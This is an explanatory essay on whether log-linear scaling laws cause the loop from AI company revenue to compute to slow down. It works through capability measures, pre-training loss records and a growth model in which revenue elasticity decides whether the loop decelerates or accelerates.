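# Whether log-linear scaling laws make a revenue-funded compute loop self-limiting

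## The loop from revenue to compute and the question it raises

In a revenue-funded compute loop, an AI company spends its revenue on computing power ("compute"), trains better models with it, and earns more revenue from those models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both depend on this loop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, calls it the "compute feedback loop". *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), describes the same cycle and says it "compounds".

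Researchers have found that each equal step up in a model's measured ability takes several times more compute than the step before. The loop from revenue to compute should therefore eventually slow, unless customers will pay enough more for each step to cover its rising cost. The scaling results alone don't show how much more they will pay.

### The links of the loop

The revenue comes from subscriptions, usage fees and some advertising. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in about $100 billion a year, according to You and Bye's figures.

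AI companies spend much of their revenue on compute, which means time on specialised chips in large data centres. They can buy the chips or rent them, and so far Anthropic has mostly rented. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) took figures from the prospectus that the company filed before offering shares to the public. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Its capital spending for the first half of the year was only $482 million, because partners such as Microsoft paid for the machines. Renting spares a company the purchase price but still commits it to future payments. The contracts that Tully counted total $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that. Companies also have to reserve capacity years ahead, as Friar points out, so they commit to the next round of compute spending before they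 have seen the revenue from the current one.

The company then splits its compute between training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text and performs tasks well. Inference is running the finished model for customers, which earns revenue while the company trains the next model. The two jobs overlap a little because both can improve performance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers still get better models from more training compute, and get further gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

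The last link, from a better model to more revenue, is the least understood. In a suggestive case given by You and Bye, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. One explanation they consider is that coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) became useful enough for a much wider market around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. But part of any such rise comes from customers catching up on what models could already do. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

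Outside funding also pays for compute. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar names private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue. Revenue and outside funding together have let OpenAI and Anthropic add compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone, and it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from an updated filing. The commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Investors can fund several turns of the loop in expectation of future revenue, but they are unlikely to do so indefinitely if that revenue doesn't arrive.

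In the June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes other self-reinforcing loops alongside this one, such as AI that speeds up AI research and robots that build more robots (Altman, 2025). The revenue loop is more ordinary and depends on customers, who decide each month what a model is worth to them.

### Why log-linear scaling looks like a brake

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes scaling laws as statistical relationships between a model's capabilities and the parameters (adjustable internal numbers), compute or data that go into it. Log-linear scaling is an especially simple case in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to a capability score.

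| Compute | Capability score |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 |

In symbols, *S* = 1 + log₁₀ *C*, where *C* is compute and *S* is the score. Raising the score from 1 to 2 takes 9 extra units of compute. The next point takes 90, and the one after that takes 900. Ord complains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that companies' charts tend to hide this because they plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where the scores form a straight line that looks like steady progress. The expense is easier to see in dollars. Running OpenAI's o3, a model from the end of 2024, in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

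An example with invented prices shows how this could stall the loop. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 billion, the first model earns $20 billion, and each further point of capability adds $20 billion in revenue. The first model's revenue easily covers the second model, which costs $10 billion. The second model earns $40 billion, but the third costs $100 billion, so the loop stalls after one turn. If investors cover the gap, the third model will earn $60 billion, but the fourth will cost $1,000 billion.

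In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord makes the general argument that steady gains from more compute require exponentially increasing inputs, and that inputs cannot increase exponentially forever. However, Ord allows that new ways of using compute may take over as the old ones run out.

The example assumes, though, that every point of capability brings in the same number of dollars, which no scaling law implies. Suppose the capability scores stay the same but each point multiplies revenue by ten. The models then earn $20 billion, $200 billion and $2,000 billion, and each earns twice what its successor costs, for as long as the world has that much to spend. If each point only triples revenue, the second model earns $60 billion, which covers 60 per cent of the third's cost, and the third earns $180 billion, which covers 18 per cent of the fourth's.

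Ben West raised this point with Ord in the same thread, suggesting that even if costs rise exponentially, the value to customers may too, in which case the economics could work. West's example was a graph by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. On a naive reading, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, so if a company had to more than double its compute to build a model that could complete the longer task, its costs would grow faster than the model's value. West found that reading implausible and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

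### Altman's three observations

In a short blog post of February 2025, *Three Observations*, Altman had already described both a factor that slows the loop and factors that speed it up. The first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This is the relationship in the table above, with data and inference counted among the resources. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman concludes from this that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

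Value grows exponentially with the capability score if each extra point multiplies it by the same factor, and super-exponentially if that factor keeps growing. For example, the first extra point might double value, the next multiply it by 4, the next by 8, and so on. Value then runs 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024, 32,768, while compute runs 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000. Value is well behind compute from the second score to the sixth. At the seventh it reaches over two million, against one million for compute, and its lead grows from there. A company that believed in such a curve would be right to keep spending if it could survive the five scores at which value is behind.

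The first observation suggests a loop that slows and the third a loop that speeds up, but neither alone determines which happens. If capability is logarithmic in compute and value is only exponential in capability, the logarithm and the exponential cancel. If each point of capability multiplies revenue by *m*, then each tenfold increase in compute also multiplies revenue by *m*, at every level. This is a power law, a relation in which each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies another by the same fixed factor. Whether the loop slows or speeds up then depends on the size of *m*, and Altman gives no number for it.

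Altman's third observation is the least supported of the three. He offers no data for it, and it concerns value to society, only part of which a company collects. A model could be very valuable to its users while competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" also means little without a scale for measuring intelligence.

The falling costs in the second observation can both help and hurt the loop. They help because the same budget buys more. The amount of compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training (the first and usually largest phase of training) has fallen about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. Ord combines this with a hardware improvement of about 1.4 times a year to get roughly fourfold. Altman's tenfold figure is much higher,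 but it refers to the cost of using a model, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. Based on the table above, a company with a flat budget would gain about 0.6 of a point each year from a fourfold yearly improvement, or one point from a tenfold improvement.

But rivals also get more efficient, and prices fall. OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80 per cent in July 2026, so customers must use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects such cuts to pay off and invokes the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently often increases total consumption of it. They have paid off so far at Anthropic, where Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that heavier usage more than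 made up for it.

### Three outcomes, and why profit is a separate matter

Growth is accelerating if its percentage rate rises over time, steady if the rate stays constant, and decelerating if the rate falls. Yearly revenues of 100, 200, 400 and 800 are steady growth, at 100 per cent a year. Revenues of 100, 200, 600 and 2,400 are accelerating. Revenues of 100, 200, 350 and 550 are decelerating, even though the company adds more money each year than the year before. A self-limiting loop is one whose growth decelerates in this sense, though it need not stop growing and may still look fast from outside.

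Revenue growth has recently both sped up and slowed down. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026, a faster annual pace than in 2025. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. A single quarter is weak evidence about the loop, because companies order compute years ahead.

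In the same quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but the loss is separate from the slower growth. Nolan traces the loss mainly to expensive compute on short-term contracts, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, profit rose slightly. A company can lose money while its growth accelerates because it is paying now for a much larger successor model, and a mature technology firm may be very profitable even as its growth slows from 50 to 20 per cent a year. Profit does affect how long a company can go on without new investors.

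A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, so Anthropic's $17 billion quarter is a run rate of $68 billion. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving the model to customers, before subtracting training and research costs. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of serving costs has a gross profit of $6 billion, and it must fund its next model from that $6 billion or from investors. OpenAI tracks a similar measure, which Fortune (2025) describes as its "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users.

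The third term is revenue elasticity (ε), the percentage rise in revenue caused by a one per cent rise in compute. If tenfold compute multiplies revenue by *m*, then ε = log₁₀ *m*, so ε is about 0.3 if revenue doubles and 1 if it rises tenfold. Because ε measures a causal effect, a correlation between compute and revenue is not enough to establish it. OpenAI has pointed out that its compute and revenue have risen together, but Ord suspects that much of the causation runs the other way, with revenue determining how much compute the company can afford.

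### How to reach a judgement

Someone who wants to know whether the loop limits itself has to work through several steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a measure of capability, and find out how much of it a company gets from ten times the compute.
2. Write the loop as an equation, and derive the condition on revenue, capability and cost under which growth accelerates.
3. Test the condition with a realistic price for each model generation, meaning each step to a new frontier model. About ten times the price of the last one is a reasonable start.
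4. Work out how strongly revenue must respond to each gain in capability for the next generation to be affordable.
5. Find how much of its revenue a company can really put into training, once it has paid to serve its customers.
6. Estimate ε from company figures, and separate the growth that compute caused from the growth that would have come anyway.
7. Ask whether ε will hold as the loop gets bigger, since an elasticity from a $10 billion business may be a poor guide to a $1,000 billion one.

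## Choosing a measure of capability and finding what extra compute buys

Whether extra compute brings diminishing returns depends on how capability is measured. Researchers mostly use three measures: how well a model predicts text, an index built from many tests, and the length of the tasks the model can complete. The same models can seem to stall on the first, improve steadily on the second and improve exponentially on the third.

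### Prediction loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 per cent would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, so lower is better. This loss is also called "log-perplexity".

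In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05:

*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million times. Toby Ord found the same relationship in the 2020 paper's graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold, and he regards this as extremely poor scaling. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before, which on this curve lowers the loss by about a fifth each time. Users nevertheless saw a very large difference between those models, which is a first reason to doubt that loss tracks what customers pay for.

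If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the 2020 curve makes compute rise as the twentieth power of accuracy. This growth is polynomial, though people often say that scaling laws demand exponentially more compute. Going from an accuracy of 1 to 2 multiplies compute by about a million, from 2 to 3 by 3,300, and from 3 to 4 by 315, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor at each step. Ord accepts the distinction but doesn't think it helps much, since computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew as the twentieth power.

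The objection is correct about loss. "Exponential" describes the compute needed under log-linear scaling, as in OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, where accuracy on a mathematics contest rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. But whether the growth in compute is exponential depends on the unit of progress. If each halving of the loss counts as one step, the 2020 power law also gives exponential growth, because each step requires a million times as much compute as the last.

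Later versions of the law add a floor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

*L* = 1070 *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.7 is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Only the loss above this floor follows a power law. Ten times the compute cuts that part by 30 per cent, and halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out. This is compatible with Ord's figure of a million times the compute, which is for halving the whole loss on a curve with no floor.

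No amount of compute will bring total loss below 1.7, so neither "polynomial" nor "exponential" describes how the compute needed to lower it grows near that floor. According to the formula, increasing compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss by 0.043, and increasing it to 10²⁷ lowers the loss by another 0.030. Measured by total loss, returns diminish even faster than under log-linear scaling.

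### From loss to an index and to task length

Most tests of AI models give a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Scores start near the bottom, rise quickly and then flatten as models approach full marks, which makes progress hard to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many such tests using a method from educational testing. The method treats each test score as an S-shaped function of a single underlying ability, and estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. An index of this kind has no built-in maximum. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that found it to be roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, a relationship called log-linear scaling.

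Fogelson and colleagues also show why an index might behave like this. If a model's error rate falls as a power law in compute, the logarithm of the error rate falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. Engineers use the same logarithmic scale when they count nines of reliability, where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fraction of a nine.

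METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, so if the error rate falls as a power law in compute, task length rises as a power law in compute.

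The three scales below use the exponent of 0.155 from the loss formula. Error rate and task length start at 1, and the index rises by one point for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Error rate | Index | Task length |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 3 | 2.9 |

Every row describes a single model. With each successive tenfold increase in compute, the error rate improves by less, the index improves by the same amount, and task length improves by more. Each extra *unit* of compute still brings a smaller gain in all three columns, since even task length grows much more slowly than compute.

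Real data roughly follow this pattern. To look for changes in the pace of progress, Epoch AI compared its index with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. It found that progress accelerated by 90 per cent on the index from April 2024 and by 40 per cent on the time horizon from October 2024. The index seems to have climbed steadily since then, from about 145 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to about 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a year later.

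The conversion between the two isn't exact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI systems, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth rate of the time horizon, which is more useful than its level for analysing the revenue-funded compute loop, also seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, while a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

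### Whether a lead in compute lasts

The choice of scale also affects whether a company that outspends its rivals stays ahead of them. This matters for the loop because customers have little reason to pay extra for a lead they can't notice.

Gundlach and colleagues modelled two developers who start with the same $1,000 training budget. One increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year, while the other never spends more than $1,000. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the poorer developer's models keep getting better too. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but both approach the same minimum loss. On the paper's formula, the gap in loss peaks a little over three years after their budgets diverge and then shrinks. With the flatter exponent from 2020, it peaks after about ten years.

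The evidence in the paper is mixed. On a widely used knowledge test, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Companies now do much of their training by having models learn from their own attempts rather than from human text, and Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their argument applies to such models.

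*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, keeps the result for loss but shows that it doesn't hold for every measure. If a measure has an upper limit, two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates will always converge on it eventually. If the measure has no upper limit and grows smoothly, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute.

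This boundary comes from taking the logarithm of compute twice. If one developer's compute grows 14-fold a year and the other's 3.9-fold, the difference between the logarithms of their compute grows every year, but the difference between the logarithms of those logarithms settles at a constant. Any capability measure that grows as fast as log log *C* therefore preserves a gap indefinitely. Task length and an index that is linear in log *C* both grow much faster than that.

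Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who both use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so they will eventually see little difference between the best model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and will always prefer the bigger model. A model company would much rather have customers like the second engineer. Chess programs have kept improving, but people who only want to beat a human champion are like the first engineer, because a cheap phone can already do that.

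Convergence can also take a long time. Even on measures with an upper limit, the gap widens before it narrows, and a company may earn a great deal in the meantime.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Another weakness of loss is that it covers only pre-training. Companies then put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and they adjust it to favour the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that limits on AI development should not rest on loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on this second stage (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

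*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) tabulates Kaplan's comparisons, which show how far apart loss and capability can be. The comparisons use Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, the product of a larger pre-training run, has the best loss of the four models and the second-worst index score. The careful conclusion is that extra pre-training improved the loss, and that reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved the index more. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people instead found GPT-4.5 disappointing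 when it came out and took it as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 such models to their loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress therefore doesn't show up in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

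Reinforcement learning still requires multiplying inputs, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the returns to reinforcement learning are also log-linear, with performance rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training. If so, a company that moves its spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning may make its first gains at low cost, but still has to multiply its spending for each further gain of the same size. The straight line also depends on how performance is scored. If the score is a percentage on a test, the line has to bend before it reaches 100, regardless of how the model's ability changes.

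### Separating compute from algorithms

Models improve over time partly because companies use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, effective compute triples even though physical compute stays the same.

Ord multiplies Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain from algorithms by fourfold yearly growth in physical training compute to get about twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. *Meek Models* uses a similar figure for algorithms, 2.8, from a 2024 study. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, get a lower number from a direct experiment. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on fairly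 easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

That experiment was likely to produce a lower figure because its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, and its methods were public, while the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. An estimate of two- to threefold a year seems fair for pre-training, but it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

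These gains matter for the loop because anyone who plots capability against time instead of compute will attribute the algorithms' contribution to compute. For example, METR first estimated that task lengths doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Physical compute grew fourfold a year, which would mean that task length rises almost in proportion to it. But effective compute grew twelvefold a year, so each tenfold increase in it only triples task length. That is still well above the 1.4-fold increase in the table of three scales, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved performance on long tasks in particular.

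Physical compute may also have contributed less than people assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the best available at the time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ord gives about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. On those numbers, the training run behind a leading model grew less than fivefold in three years. The companies' total use of compute grew far more, but that compute also went into experiments and serving customers.

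Ord argues that better algorithms don't change how capability scales with compute, because they reduce the compute needed for every model by the same factor. Each further step in capability still requires the same multiple of compute as before. Fogelson and colleagues cite newer research in which much of the algorithmic progress improves the exponent itself, so larger models benefit more. If that is right, a tenfold increase in compute improves capability more now than it did a few years ago, and exponents measured in 2020 lead to underestimates of the gain.

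### The fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should use pre-training loss as a shared measure of progress, because other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

The record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was not in their training data. 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model has since reached 0.732. That drop means the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 48 per cent.

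Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law with a floor, we would expect the decline to slow unless effective compute suddenly began to grow much faster.

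The size of the jump depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It also depends on how flat the earlier stretch was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and got two years of delayed improvements at once. gw calls this explanation for both the flat stretch and the jump "the null hypothesis to beat". If it is correct, the pace since February is partly catching up and may not last.

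Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code and the test sample is code. Ivanov's results weaken that suspicion a little, since open-weight models had similar results on code and web text. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026, which is harder to explain. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use a long string of output tokens to work through a problem, and that this skill can raise test scores when loss does not change. Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly.

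The main limitation for estimating returns to compute, which Raschka noticed on the day of publication, is that OpenAI plotted loss against date without saying how much compute each model used. The same curve could come from a hundredfold increase in compute or from better training data, and the two would imply very different costs for the next model. The acceleration is good evidence that pre-training still produces gains, but it doesn't yet show whether a tenfold increase in compute yields more than it used to.

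### Why revenue settles the choice of scale

None of these scales is the true one, and analyzing the loop doesn't require choosing one. A company pays for compute and collects revenue in dollars, so the units used to measure capability in between cancel out.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to an index, triples task length and doubles revenue. Revenue then doubles with every 10 index points, which sounds like explosive growth. But it rises only as the 0.63 power of task length, which sounds like diminishing returns, and someone using that measure might try to explain this by asking what longer tasks are worth to customers. The revenue elasticity ε is 0.3 with either measure, because revenue still doubles when compute rises tenfold.

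In symbols, if *R* is revenue and *S* is any capability score,

ε = (d ln *R* / d*S*) × (d*S* / d ln *C*)

Stretching the scale for *S* makes one factor larger and the other smaller by the same proportion. Altman's first observation concerns only the second factor and his third only the first, so neither alone can show whether the loop limits itself. Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar view by starting from compute growth. Their results depend on the leading companies continuing to increase their compute exponentially. Because that requires revenue to keep up, they call revenue "a singularly important metric of AI capabilities".

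The elasticity still depends on how compute is defined. Companies buy physical compute, so that is the quantity to use, with algorithms held fixed. Revenue that better algorithms would have brought in without extra spending belongs in background revenue growth (*h*). In practice, the effects of physical compute and better algorithms are hard to separate, because researchers find many of the better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute.

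## Writing the loop as an equation and finding when it accelerates

We can find how fast the loop grows by writing and solving equations for its three links, from compute to capability, from capability to revenue, and from revenue back to compute. The continuous version used here assumes that every dollar of revenue buys compute at once and that the compute immediately earns more revenue. Companies actually wait months or years between these steps, but the continuous version is easier to solve and gives the same dividing line between accelerating and slowing growth.

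Let *C* be the company's stock of compute, counted in multiples of what it has today, so that *C* starts at 1. If the company always uses the same fraction of its stock for training, training compute grows in proportion to *C*. Under log-linear scaling, the capability score is then

*S* = *S*₀ + *a* ln *C*

where *S*₀ is today's score and *a* is the number of points gained when compute rises 2.72-fold. A score that gains one point per tenfold increase has *a* = 0.43.

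Revenue *R* depends on *S* in some way that we can leave open for now. The company spends a fixed share *s* of revenue on new compute at a price *p* per unit, so the compute it adds each year is

d*C*/d*t* = (*s*/*p*) × *R*

With revenue of $10 billion, a share of one half and a price of $1 billion per unit, the company adds 5 units a year. Dividing both sides by *C* gives the growth rate of compute, which is (*s*/*p*) × *R*/*C*. If *s* and *p* stay fixed, the growth rate rises only when revenue grows faster than compute.

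*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in round numbers. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 per cent. At 400 units of input, it must add 4 units to keep growing at 1 per cent, which takes 40 units of output. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled by then and slows down if it has less than doubled.

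The share *s* and the price *p* affect how fast the loop runs, but not whether the growth rate rises or falls as the company gets bigger, which depends on *R*/*C*. A company that doubles *s* doubles its growth rate at every level of compute.

### When each point of capability adds the same revenue

Suppose first that revenue is proportional to the capability score, as in the earlier example where each point added $20 billion. Raising compute from 1 to 10 units raises the score from 1 to 2. Revenue doubles, but the stock of compute is ten times as large, so compute's growth rate falls to a fifth of its original value. At 100 units the score is 3, and the growth rate is 3 per cent of its original value.

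If compute began by growing threefold a year, its growth would slow to about 25 per cent a year after the first tenfold increase and about 3 per cent after the second. The first tenfold increase would take 5 years and the second 31. The slowdown starts immediately and doesn't depend on the price of chips or on how much of its revenue the company reinvests. Compute keeps growing, and the company buys slightly more every year, but the purchases soon become tiny compared with what it already owns.

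### When each point multiplies revenue

Now suppose that each point multiplies revenue by the same factor. In symbols, *R* = *R*₀ e^(*b*(*S* − *S*₀)), where *R*₀ is today's revenue and *b* measures how strongly revenue responds to a point of capability. Substituting the formula for *S* makes the exponential cancel the logarithm, leaving

*R* = *R*₀ *C*^(*ab*)

Revenue is now a power law in compute, and its exponent *ab* is the revenue elasticity ε. The equation for the loop becomes

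d*C*/d*t* = *g* *C*^ε

where *g* = *sR*₀/*p* is the growth rate at the start. Dividing both sides by *C*^ε and integrating gives, for any ε other than 1,

*C*^(1−ε) = 1 + (1 − ε)*gt*

with *t* in years. The three kinds of growth come from the sign of 1 − ε.

If ε is below 1, the right-hand side rises linearly with time, and compute equals the right-hand side raised to the power 1/(1 − ε). Compute eventually grows as the square of time at ε = 0.5 and as time to the power 2.5 at ε = 0.6, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The capability score is proportional to the logarithm of compute, so it rises more and more slowly, as the logarithm of time.

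If ε equals 1, the equation becomes d*C*/d*t* = *gC*, the same as for compound interest. Compute grows exponentially at the constant rate *g*, and capability rises in a straight line.

If ε is above 1, the term 1 − ε is negative and the right-hand side falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, at time

*t*\* = 1/((ε − 1)*g*)

Compute is that shrinking number raised to a negative power, so it passes every finite level before *t*\*. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that this happens even without an exact power law, as long as growth above some level is always at least a constant times that level raised to a power greater than 1. They also prove that a power of 1 or less can't produce an asymptote if its coefficient stays bounded.

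Human population growth accelerated in this way for a long time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill tabulate five doublings, from about 200 million people in the year 0 to 6.4 billion in 2000, which took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways of farming it, so doubling the population more than doubled the output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is ε = 2 in the notation used here.

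### Growth times from the same starting point

If compute starts out growing at a threefold yearly rate, then *g* = ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows how long each tenfold increase takes in each case.

| ε | First tenfold increase | Second | Third |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 3.4 years | 8.6 years | 21.7 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.3 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

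Each tenfold increase takes 10^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. At ε = 0.6 that factor is 2.5, so a company that gains a point of capability in a little over three years waits almost nine for the next. At ε = 1.3 the factor is 0.50, so each wait is half as long as the last. The infinite series of waits (1.5 years, 0.8, 0.4 and so on) adds up to about 3.0 years, which is where the asymptote lies.

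Annual growth rates also diverge quickly. At ε = 0.6, compute grows 2.5-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. At ε = 1.3, it grows 3.8-fold in the first year and 9.5-fold in the second. In the third year it would have to grow more than 80,000-fold, which the chip industry could not supply.

That last figure is a reason not to take the asymptote literally. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite, and treats the asymptote's date as a time by which factors outside the model must dominate. Ord also proves that there can be no asymptote if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, however large the gain per turn. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect returns to fall as a system nears physical limits, so that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve. The model with ε = 1.3 is still useful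 for predicting the first year or two.

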